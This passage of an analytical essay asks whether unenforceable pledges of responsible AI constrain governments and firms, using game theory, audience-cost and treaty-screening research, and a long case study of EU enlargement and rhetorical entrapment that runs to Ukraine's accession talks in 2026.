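# Do public pledges of responsible AI constrain the governments and firms that make them?

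## What it would mean for a pledge to bind

Governments and AI companies have published many promises about how they will build and use AI. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for military AI in 2020. Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several laboratories have described conditions under which they would stop training or releasing a model. Courts cannot enforce most of these documents. Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about whether such promises matter, mostly in studies of treaties, military threats and constitutions. The useful concepts come from their work.

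A pledge is a public statement by a government or firm about its own future conduct, whether or not the law enforces it. It binds if its maker later acts differently from how it would have acted without the pledge. This is a stricter test than compliance, because a company that promises to go on doing what it already finds profitable can keep its promise without changing its behavior.

### Cheap talk

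Sceptics tend to dismiss unenforceable pledges as cheap talk. The phrase is a technical term in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what a listener believes. A government or firm would lose nothing by making or breaking a pledge of this kind.

A claim can still be informative when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who does not. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the harder job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that she is able.

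Most real situations fall somewhere between these, and Crawford and Sobel analysed them in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Say the applicant's true ability is *t* and she would like the employer to believe it is *t* + *b*, a bit higher. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would pad it, the employer would discount it, and she would pad it further to make up for the discount. But she can credibly say which of a few broad ranges her ability falls into, because she could then exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, which would land her in a job she can't handle. The larger *b* is, the broader the ranges have to be. Where interests are directly opposed, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, both sides do no better than they would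 if the reports were meaningless.

On this model, a vague pledge may convey as much as a company with mixed motives credibly can, so it is not necessarily a sign of bad faith.

But a pledge concerns what the speaker will do, not only what the speaker knows, so Farrell and Rabin add a further test. They call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call it self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests.

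A promise to work hard on a joint project can give the promiser no reason to keep it and the listener no reason to believe it. Suppose two partners face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a lone slacker gets 8 and leaves the hard worker with 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. Each also wants the other to work hard regardless, so each will promise effort, and neither promise is credible.

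In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. Here "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by joining him. It isn't self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt the stag, which gets him 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talk would in practice do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. They also note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

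Whether public pledges can bind rival AI companies depends a good deal on which of these games the companies are playing. Pledges could help them coordinate if each would be careful so long as the others were, but pledges alone will achieve nothing if each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they would first have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour. Rosenstock also mentions the possibility that even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices while their competitors skip them. In that case, a pledge has to expose the company to some loss if it is to bind.

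### Tied hands and sunk costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can send. Leaders tie their hands when they create audience costs, which are losses of support, standing or trust that they suffer only if others later see them fail to follow through. They sink costs when they pay up front, for instance by mobilising troops.

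Only tied hands change what the leader has reason to do afterwards. Suppose an AI laboratory promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and spends $50 million (an invented figure) on a testing team. The spending is evidence of sincerity, since a laboratory that meant to skip the tests would probably have kept its money. A year later, a rival is about to launch and the laboratory considers skipping the tests. The $50 million is now a sunk cost, gone whether or not the laboratory runs them, so it gives the laboratory no reason to keep its promise. Only the consequences of skipping the tests can still deter it, such as losing customers, staff or a government contract, or perhaps facing a lawsuit.

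Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls this the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused. In practice, measures tend to mix the two. For example, once the laboratory has hired its testers, it employs people who would notice a skipped test and might resign over it or talk to a journalist.

Tying one's own hands is a form of self-binding, which means deliberately limiting one's own, or one's successors', future choices. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now knows that he must be the one to swerve. The move works only by changing what the opponent expects. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses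 and the Sirens* (1979), was more interested in a case with no opponent. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he protects himself from that later wish by ordering his crew beforehand to tie him to the mast.

Elster came to distrust the idea that a nation adopting a constitution is like Ulysses, binding itself while its judgment is sound. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he warned that constitutions often bind other people, as when founders restrict later generations or a majority faction restricts its rivals. Pledges about AI can raise the same concern. A government that publishes principles in its last year in office is mostly restricting its successor, much as leaders of new democracies have used human rights treaties to restrict theirs. A company's founders may likewise want to restrict future investors. Such a pledge can still bind, but the people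 it restricts never chose it and may see no reason to honour it.

A pledge can also bind makers who were insincere when they made it, through rhetorical entrapment. This is the pressure to act on values one has professed, because open inconsistency would damage one's standing. The standard example is the European Union's eastward enlargement, in which reluctant member governments came under pressure to honor their earlier declarations.

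### A rule for keeping or breaking a pledge

A simple rule brings these ideas together. Let *G* be what the maker gains by breaking the pledge, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, *A* the audience penalty if they do, and *L* the legal penalty. The maker keeps the pledge if

*G* ≤ *p* × (*A* + *L*)

and breaks it otherwise. All the numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Gain from breaking | Chance of exposure | Audience penalty | Legal penalty | Expected penalty | What the maker does |
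|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | Breaks |
| Legal penalty added | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 7.5 | Breaks |
| Exposure more likely | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 16 | Keeps |
| Both changes | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 20 | Keeps |
| Both changes, larger gain | 30 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 20 | Breaks |

Initially, the maker expects to lose 6 and gain 10 by breaking the pledge, so it breaks it. If the probability of exposure rises to 0.8 and the law adds a penalty of 5, the expected loss rises to 20 and the maker keeps the pledge. Better exposure accounts for most of the increase in this example. The fine alone would not have been enough, because the maker would probably never have had to pay it. With other numbers a fine could matter more than inspection, but a penalty of any size is a weak deterrent where nobody can see the conduct. A maker that decouples, meaning it keeps a pledge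 on paper without changing its practice, is betting that *p* is low.

The last row shows why years of good behaviour may be weak evidence that a pledge will hold. A pledge that held while the gain from breaking it was 10 can fail when the gain reaches 30, even though the pledge and its audience have not changed.

The rule so far leaves out revision, which matters a great deal when makers write their own pledges. The maker can rewrite or withdraw the pledge so that the new conduct no longer breaks it. Revision usually happens in the open, so the maker can't expect it to go unnoticed. But the charge is milder ("they changed their policy" instead of "they lied"), and the legal penalty for breach may no longer apply, because there is no breach. Suppose revision costs 4. In the fourth row of the table, where open breach would cost 20, the maker now rewrites the pledge and gains 10, for a net gain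 of 6. A pledge therefore survives only if the gain from escaping it exceeds neither the cost of breach nor the cost of revision. Heavier penalties for breach don't raise the cost of revision, and they give the maker one more reason to revise.

Leaders who issue threats have long used similar ways out. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) list several from earlier historical research. A leader can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that some minor gesture has already fulfilled the threat, or that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat against Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Snyder and Borghard also cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can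 shape the public's view of a crisis, particularly by pointing to new information. AI changes so fast that governments and firms can usually find new circumstances to cite when they abandon a pledge.

### Whether audiences punish broken words

The parts of the rule that do not depend on courts depend on *A*, and scholars disagree about how large *A* is. Leaders who expect the public to punish them severely for an empty threat will avoid making one, so the cases in which the punishment would have been greatest never occur.

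Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments inside public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a hypothetical US president facing a foreign crisis. They were randomly assigned a version in which the president either threatened to use force and then backed down, or stayed out from the start. The crisis ended the same way in both, so the difference in approval measures how much the president lost by breaking a commitment. Tomz found this loss across a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. It was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down, and it was largest among politically active citizens. When respondents explained their disapproval, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

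The experiments show that *A* is above zero, but not that it is large enough to outweigh *G*. Trager makes this point about war in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noting that Tomz did not measure audience costs against the political costs of fighting, and that without this comparison nobody can tell whether a threat is credible.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that the effect matters much outside surveys. They examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any leaders who suffered politically at home for failing to carry out a threat. They give four reasons. Leaders avoid clear commitments and keep their threats vague. Publics care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They also care about national honour whether or not anyone has issued a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive threats do not reason about democratic politics in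 the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard also object that Tomz's surveys draw respondents' attention directly to the broken threat, which news coverage need not do.

One of their examples shows how easily an observer can mistake public anger for an audience cost. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's hard-line diplomatic correspondence. The public was already furious with France, and hawks in the cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. He would have faced a backlash for retreating even if he had published nothing, though publication made it look as if he had deliberately committed himself.

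Defenders of the theory answer that audience costs are hard to see because they deter leaders from making reckless threats. Snyder and Borghard partly agree, but reply that a threat doesn't bind a leader who runs no risk of punishment for abandoning it. They add that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, with consequences that historians can check. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to use it.

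All of this concerns threats, and a pledge of responsible conduct is closer to a promise of restraint. Many citizens are relieved when a leader backs out of a threatened war, but people who wanted a company to show restraint lose something when it drops a safety promise. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that if the public punishes inconsistency as such, it should also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in. They tested this idea in a survey experiment.

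Audiences will probably punish a broken AI pledge mainly when they already cared about what it promised, as Snyder and Borghard's historical finding suggests. A company's engineers may object to military contracts, for example, while almost nobody minds a missed reporting deadline. A pledge can still give people who already care a specific text to cite, but it is unlikely to make others care.

### Constraint and screening

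Governments and firms may keep a pledge without the pledge having changed their behavior, because those who signed may be the ones who would have behaved that way anyway. This selection effect is called screening. It has been a worry about treaties since Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done without them.

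Researchers have debated whether treaty commitments bind by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the years observed and non-signatories in about 76 per cent. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for economic conditions and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

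Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug, so nobody can separate the drug's effect from the condition of the patients who chose it. The timing also raises doubts about the effect of signing, because among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. Other things being equal, their behaviour in those years was already indistinguishable from that of existing signatories. The IMF generally urged members to sign only after they had cut their restrictions, which helps explain the timing.

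A government's determination to liberalise could explain both its signing and its good conduct, and no dataset measures determination directly. Von Stein therefore built a statistical model to allow for unmeasured causes. It estimates one equation for which states sign and separate equations for how signatories and non-signatories behave, then tests whether the unexplained parts of the signing and behaviour equations are correlated. The correlation was strong for signatories, and the unmeasured conditions that led a state to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself does little to constrain states.

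Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty would hurt a government, only governments that expect to comply will sign, so we should expect screening when a commitment has force. If a government that signed in good faith later faces a crisis it didn't foresee, its signature gives it a reason to keep complying that an uncommitted government lacks. They add that countries may improve their conduct before signing because they are about to stake their reputation on it, in which case the treaty also caused part of that improvement.

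They also dispute the arithmetic, arguing that von Stein's model still shows an effect of 13 percentage points, compared with Simmons's 27, and that most of the gap comes from other modelling choices, mainly how each study handles the passage of time. Even on the smallest estimates, a country one year past its last restriction had a 24 per cent chance of reimposing restrictions if it had not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it had.

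Simmons and Hopkins then tried another method, pairing countries that signed with countries that had not but looked the same beforehand, including in how often they had restricted payments over the previous four years. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the countries they were paired with, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

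That interval is wide, and, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, matching can't remove unmeasured differences. But they are right that evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. The safest reading of the exchange is that Article VIII probably constrained its signatories somewhat, but much less than a plain comparison of signers with non-signers suggests.

AI pledges start from a weaker position than treaties. A state cannot formally rescind its acceptance of Article VIII, whereas a company can change a pledge on its website in an afternoon. Simmons and Hopkins argue that treaties also put more reputation at stake than ordinary policy declarations do. There are far too few frontier AI companies to match signers with similar non-signers, so the best available evidence is what happened to a pledge once keeping it went against its maker's interests. At that point, a maker that had promised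 only what it already wanted to do has no further reason to comply.

### Four questions for each case

- How exact was the promise? An observer can catch a breach of "we will not release a model before an outside body has tested it". Nobody can catch a breach of "we will act responsibly", and the chance of exposure is then close to zero however closely people watch.
- When did the promise become costly? Compliance before that date fits screening as well as it fits constraint.
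- What did the maker then do? It may have kept the pledge at a visible loss, broken it openly, carried on in private while leaving the text in place, or rewritten the text. If it rewrote the text, the order of events matters, since a revision published a week before the new conduct suggests a different motive from one made two years earlier.
- Who invoked the pledge, and with what result? Employees, customers, legislators, courts and rival firms can all quote a pledge back at its maker. If none of them did, any good conduct probably had another cause. If they did and the maker changed course, the next thing to find out is whether they had some other hold over it, such as a contract or a vote.

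## European Union enlargement: governments held to their own words

In March 1998 the European Union opened an accession process with ten formerly communist countries and began detailed negotiations with five of them: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Most member governments had tried to delay this in the early 1990s, and several expected to lose money or influence. Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), argued that they agreed to enlargement because western European governments had promised a united, democratic Europe for decades and could not refuse to build it without losing face in front of one another.

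The case is a good test of whether public commitments alone can constrain governments. No court could make the Union admit a country, and no government risked losing an election by opposing enlargement, since public support for it was low and falling. Almost the only actors who could punish a government for contradicting its commitments were other governments and the Union's own institutions.

### Who stood to gain

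Schimmelfennig sorted the fifteen member governments into six "drivers", which wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement, and nine "brakemen", which did not. His trade figures for 1996 partly explain the split.

| Member state | Position | Share of EU exports to Central and Eastern Europe (%) | Share of EU economic output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Driver | 41.2 | 27.4 |
| Austria | Driver | 8.8 | 2.7 |
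| Britain | Driver | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| Finland | Driver | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Sweden | Driver | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Denmark | Driver | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Italy | Brakeman | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| France | Brakeman | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| Netherlands | Brakeman | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | Brakemen | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Spain | Brakeman | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Greece | Brakeman | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ireland | Brakeman | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Portugal | Brakeman | 0.2 | 1.3 |

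The member states that pushed for enlargement produced half of the Union's output but sent 64 per cent of its exports to Central and Eastern Europe. Most of them were also close enough to suffer from any wars or economic collapse there. Britain was the exception, since it traded little with the region and had no border near it. Its Conservative governments seem to have hoped that enlargement would make the Union less closely integrated.

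The poorer members had the most to lose from enlargement. Around 80 per cent of the Union's budget went on farm support and aid to less developed regions, and the candidates would have qualified for much of both. Their economies amounted to only 3 per cent of the Union's gross national product, but their productive land equalled 44 per cent of the Union's. Without reform, the budget would have had to grow by between a fifth and two thirds. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland, which benefited most from the existing arrangements, could expect smaller payments after any reform. France worried more about power, since the new members seemed likely to side with Germany.

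The members reluctant to enlarge also had more bargaining power. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, only three of the twelve members were pushing for enlargement. Most of the candidates did between 40 and 65 per cent of their trade with the Union, while Central and Eastern Europe accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of the members' external trade, so a candidate that closed its markets would have hurt itself most. Germany could not credibly threaten to form a separate arrangement with the region either, because over half its trade was with its EU partners and only 9 per cent was with the region.

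The early negotiations reflected this balance of power. The Union offered association agreements and signed the first in December 1991. They freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the goods in which the candidates could compete. The agreements recorded membership as the candidates' objective but not the Union's. Yet in June 1993, at a summit in Copenhagen, the same governments agreed that the associated countries "shall become members of the European Union". Schimmelfennig asks why they went beyond association, which suited most of them well.

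### How the trap closed

His answer begins with declarations that required nothing of governments when they made them. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1958 allowed any European state to apply, and in it the founders called on other peoples who shared their ideal to join them. During the Cold War, Western leaders repeated the offer in speeches without having to act on it, since no country in the Soviet bloc could take it up. In December 1989, weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, the heads of government declared at Strasbourg that their objective remained "overcoming the divisions of Europe".

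When the new democracies asked to join, members would have to give something up to keep their old promise. The applicants' governments had almost nothing to bargain with except the Union's own statements, so they quoted them. Hungary's government pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, treating economic problems as secondary, and asked for the same treatment. Supporters of enlargement within the Community made similar appeals. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher argued that the Community could not call these countries "part of Europe" and then turn them away as if it were too exclusive a club. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission (the Union's executive), complained of politicians "making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

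This could work even if the candidates and the member states that favored enlargement were acting out of self-interest. Their interests happened to coincide with the Union's professed values, so they could present a national advantage as a matter of principle. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms.

The governments resisting enlargement stopped objecting in public, though they did not change their minds. According to the memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to the French president François Mitterrand, Mitterrand felt morally awkward resisting the Germans and the candidates. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced, "I have confidence in the French President's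 word." Small concessions like this made each later refusal more embarrassing.

The Commission helped enlargement along. It exceeded its instructions by writing into the draft association agreements that these would help the candidates towards membership, and no member government formally objected. Its 1992 report on enlargement treated accession almost as settled policy. Governments hardly discussed the report before they committed themselves to enlargement at Copenhagen the following year, although they argued hard over minor trade concessions. That contrast is some of the best evidence that the reluctant governments' interests had not changed.

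A government under this kind of pressure may try to escape it by playing down the value, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies to the case, or appealing to a competing value. Schimmelfennig names two limits on these tactics. A clear and consistent norm is hard to reinterpret, and a speaker who wants to remain credible has to stay consistent with what he has said before and in other settings.

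France appealed to a competing value, deeper integration, and argued that it should come first because new members would dilute the Union. The objection was respectable and might have embarrassed the British, who wanted dilution, but it gave France no grounds to refuse Germany and the Commission, which had always demanded both enlargement and deeper integration. In 1997 Belgium, France and Italy declared that institutional reform was an "indispensable condition of enlargement". But they took care to deny that they meant to block it, and other governments hesitated to sign for fear of looking hostile to the candidates.

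Discrediting the candidates was no easier. A sceptic could question the democratic credentials of Vladimír Mečiar's government in Slovakia, but could hardly question those of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa, who had opposed communist rule. Sceptics could correctly say that the candidates weren't ready to join, but supporters of enlargement agreed and asked only for a promise of membership once the candidates were ready.

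### Interests, payments and silence

Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of what motivated the governments that were reluctant to enlarge the EU. His main indicator is that they never voiced certain objections, but a government may keep quiet because it is ashamed, because it doesn't care much, or because it is saving its objections for later bargaining. Védrine's memoir comes closest to direct testimony, but it concerns only one government.

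In *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003) argue that enlargement needs little explanation. The ten incoming economies were worth less than 5 per cent of the existing members' combined output, so admitting them could not do much harm. One forecast put the existing members' long-term gain at about €10 billion, considerably more than the cost to the budget, and they would also benefit from a stable eastern border. Industrial trade was already almost free, so most of the disruption from competition had happened before accession. Moravcsik and Vachudova allow idealism "a supporting role" and remark that governments profess it most strongly when it matches their interests.

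The forecast comes from a 1997 study by Baldwin, Francois and Portes. Schimmelfennig cites the same study for the extra strain enlargement would put on the budget. The two findings are compatible, because the Union as a whole could gain while Greece or Portugal lost. Enlargement required unanimity, so any member that stood to lose could have blocked it, and the total gain cannot explain why none did.

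Schneider argues in *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009) that reluctant members accepted enlargement because the countries that gained from it compensated them. In the 1980s France and Ireland feared competition from Spain's 17,000 fishing boats, and dropped their objections when Spain agreed to wait seven to ten years for full access to the common fisheries policy. Greece held out over regional aid until the Union created a new programme of transfers, for which Germany raised its budget contribution. Pluemper and Schneider (2007), in *Discriminatory EU Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains*, likewise argue that phasing in new members' rights compensates the existing members who lose most.

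The eastern candidates made similar concessions. They accepted lower farm subsidies, long waits before their citizens could work freely across the Union, and a cap on payments from the EU budget at 4 per cent of their own output. Germany, which had pushed for enlargement, was among the member states that insisted on restricting the movement of workers.

Compensation explains the terms of entry better than it explains the original commitment. The governments reluctant to enlarge promised membership in 1993 without any offer of compensation, and when talks opened in 1998, member governments had still not agreed on the reforms that would determine how much the reluctant ones would lose. But each government kept a veto over the final treaty, so agreeing to negotiate was less of a sacrifice than it looks. The reluctant governments may simply have expected to negotiate good compensation later.

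Professed values probably led the reluctant governments to accept that enlargement would happen, and bargaining then decided who would pay for it. Schimmelfennig later divided the process in much the same way in a published debate, *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024). On either account, the professed values shaped only part of the outcome.

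### Turkey, and the vetoes that shame did not stop

Turkey was a harder candidate. It was poorer and more agricultural than any member, had about 70 million people, most of them Muslim, and was an unstable democracy with a bad human rights record. The Union had agreed in 1963 to consider admitting it, but left it off the list of candidates in 1997. Two years later the Union added Turkey to the list, although its record had barely improved. Shame had little to do with the reversal, which came after Turkey had broken off talks over Cyprus and threatened to keep the Union's military missions from using NATO facilities, and after Germany and Greece had softened their positions.

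Once Turkey was a candidate, the Union had to judge it by the criteria it applied to other candidates. In 2002 the member governments promised to open negotiations "without delay" if Turkey met the political conditions by the end of 2004. Turkey then reformed its courts, tightened civilian control over the army and extended Kurdish rights, and the Commission recommended opening talks. They began in October 2005, even though French and Dutch voters had by then rejected the Union's proposed constitution and Angela Merkel, who wanted to offer Turkey only a "privileged partnership", was about to become German chancellor. Opponents of Turkish membership found that they couldn't decently break the promise, although they would never have made it themselves.

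Just over a year later, the governments were no longer constrained by their earlier words. Turkey had agreed to admit ships and aircraft from Cyprus but refused to do so, and in December 2006 the Union suspended eight chapters of the negotiations. Turkey's supporters had to accept this because they had always argued that the same rules should apply to everyone. Cyprus blocked further chapters in 2009, and the member governments froze the talks in 2018 as Turkish democracy deteriorated.

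If shame restrains governments, they should rarely veto a candidate without a reason that shared norms support. Ulrich Sedelmeier, another contributor to the 2024 debate, tested this on eleven vetoes in EU and NATO enlargement since 1963. He counted a veto as consistent with Schimmelfennig's theory if shared norms could justify it, or if the vetoing government had moved away from liberal democracy and so had little reason to care about those norms. Three vetoes fit the theory, four were unclear and four contradicted it.

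Greece cast two of the contrary vetoes, keeping North Macedonia out of NATO from 2008 and out of EU negotiations from 2009 because of a quarrel over the country's name. Slovenia held up Croatia over a maritime border. France blocked North Macedonia in 2019, and President Macron barely tried to connect the refusal to shared norms. (Sedelmeier's closing discussion also puts Bulgaria's 2020 veto of North Macedonia among the contrary cases, though his table marks it as unclear, and it counts Greece's two vetoes as one.)

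Even the three consistent cases give only limited support to the idea that governments are bound by their words. In one, Cyprus had a legitimate complaint against Turkey. In the other two, Turkey and Hungary obstructed Sweden's entry to NATO without a legitimate reason, and these cases are consistent with the theory only because it did not predict that such governments would feel ashamed. They support the theory's account of when shame fails but provide no evidence that shame works.

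Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are a poor sample. Governments usually object in private, and the Union's institutions then hold back the proposal, so a fair count would include every decision for or against every candidate. He concedes that some of those decisions would count against his theory, including the Union's long refusal to offer Ukraine any prospect of membership, but many others would support it, because the Union was rejecting countries that fell short of its democratic standards. All four vetoes that contradict his theory also came after 2005, by which time he thinks the conditions for entrapment had weakened.

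### What changed after 2005, and what Ukraine changed back

He points to two developments. The countries still waiting to join were never as democratic as the central European candidates had been when they entered, so their supporters had a weaker case. And the failed referendums of 2005, above all the French one, made enlargement a matter of mass politics. Governments are harder to embarrass in Brussels when they fear their voters, and the Eurosceptic parties that campaigned against enlargement had never professed the values in question. Sedelmeier makes a similar point about France's vetoes, and adds that governments had largely ignored public opinion before the 2004 enlargement, even though it was fairly negative then too.

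In the same debate, the political scientist Sandra Lavenex argues that if professing human rights entraps the Union, the same should happen with refugees from outside Europe. European governments have written a right to asylum into treaties and directives, yet they invest heavily in preventing people from arriving to claim it, which is decoupling on a large scale. Schimmelfennig answers that the Union has promised membership to European states but never promised to treat outsiders as members. Refugees also have no government in the negotiations with an interest in holding the Union to its promise.

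Ukraine applied to join the European Union in February 2022, on the fifth day of Russia's full-scale invasion, and became an official candidate that June. President Zelenskyy repeatedly told European audiences that Ukrainians were defending the values on which the Union was founded, and European leaders soon said the same. In 2023 Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, urged the Union to be ready for new members by 2030 and agreed with the German chancellor that "Europe must keep its promises".

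Antoaneta Dimitrova reads this as entrapment. She disputes the alternative explanation that the war gave the Union a security reason to enlarge, pointing out that Russian and Chinese influence in the western Balkans had worried it for years without speeding up accession there, and that the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without offering it EU-style integration. These are fair reasons to think security was not enough by itself. But we can't use them to separate the effect of the speeches from the shock of the invasion, since the two arrived together.

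Schimmelfennig agrees that the war restored several of the missing conditions. Next to Russia, the differences between members and candidates looked small. Attention moved from the candidates' courts and corruption to Russia's breach of international law, and voters who had been wary of enlargement felt solidarity with Ukraine. By fighting for its survival in the name of European values, Ukraine had also given about the strongest proof of commitment possible. But he does not think the old democratic standard has revived. Among the countries hoping to join, only Moldova came near the score of Croatia, the newest member, on the Liberal Democracy Index compiled by the research project V-Dem. He expects the complaints about unfinished reforms to return if the Russian threat recedes.

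Appeals to values could not overcome Hungary's opposition. In December 2023 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Dimitrova reports that he did so as part of a deal in which the Commission released €10.2 billion that it had frozen over Hungary's breaches of the rule of law.

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, approved the first group of Ukraine's negotiating chapters in June 2026, after Kyiv agreed to protect the rights of its Hungarian minority, as Xinhua reported in *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026). The Union's own criteria include minority rights, but Hungary then held up the last two groups, on agriculture and the environment, without explaining why. It withdrew its objections in November, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria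 renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE* (2026). Diplomats attributed the delay to domestic politics and the new government's wish not to look too accommodating towards Kyiv. All 27 members must still agree on a common position before those chapters formally open.

### The candidates' own promises

The countries that joined had also made promises. At Copenhagen in 1993, the Union required candidates to have stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. They also needed a working market economy and the ability to take on all EU law.

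While membership was pending, candidates mostly did what they had promised. Moravcsik and Vachudova describe the negotiations as little more than a check that each country had adopted EU law, "chapter by chapter and page by page". Governments created independent civil services, overhauled their courts and stopped bailing out failing but influential industries. In a few areas, mainly the rights of ethnic minorities, they had to meet standards that the existing members never set for themselves.

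Moravcsik and Vachudova do not find this puzzling. The candidates expected long-term gains of between €23 billion and €50 billion, and staying outside while their neighbours joined could have been disastrous. In terms of the rule in the previous section, the Commission's inspections made exposure very likely, and the penalty for failure was exclusion. Few pledges have had such strong incentives behind them, and embarrassment added little to those incentives.

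Joining the Union removed most of the pressure on governments to keep their promises. In the 1996–97 ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political freedom, Hungary and Poland both had the best possible mark for political rights and the second best for civil liberties. On its separate measure of democratic transition, only the Czech Republic did better among the ten candidates. Hungary joined in 2004, and from 2010 Orbán's government eroded the rule of law in the name of "illiberal democracy". By 2024 the political scientist Thomas Risse was describing the country as an electoral autocracy, meaning roughly that it held elections without the other safeguards of democracy. Poland's democracy also declined, though less far. Both countries had among the best records of the applicants and still failed to keep their promises, so screening before entry did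 not guarantee how a government would behave ten years later.

Risse judges that reminding Orbán of Hungary's commitments achieved nothing. Shaming works only on people who want the good opinion of those shaming them, and Orbán drew his support at home from defying them. Poland's leaders seem to have been more susceptible. Dimitrova thinks their early declarations of support for Ukraine still constrained them somewhat when Polish farmers protested against Ukrainian grain. The constraint was weak, because Poland, along with Hungary and Slovakia, banned the grain in September 2023, although the Union sets trade policy for all its members.

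The Union has since tried to rebuild the penalties it gave up when countries joined. It now monitors the rule of law in member states and can impose financial sanctions on those that backslide, as The Loop's *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU's enlargement dilemma* explains. The money clearly mattered to Orbán. But the deal of December 2023 shows that the Union may ease this pressure when it needs a member's cooperation on something else, since releasing Hungary's frozen funds became part of the bargain.

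Voters did more, removing the governing populists in Poland, and Magyar's government in Hungary has committed itself to upholding the rule of law. The conditions have become harder to accept for the countries still waiting to join. *EU leverage and national interests in the Balkans* (2013) points out that the Union now concentrates on independent institutions and corruption, which threatens the wealth and power of the people who have to carry out the reforms.

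### When entrapment works

The enlargement cases suggest that a government is likely to act on values it would rather forget under these conditions:

- It has professed the value in public, in terms too definite to reinterpret easily.
- It wants the respect of a group whose members meet often and expect to go on dealing with one another for years.
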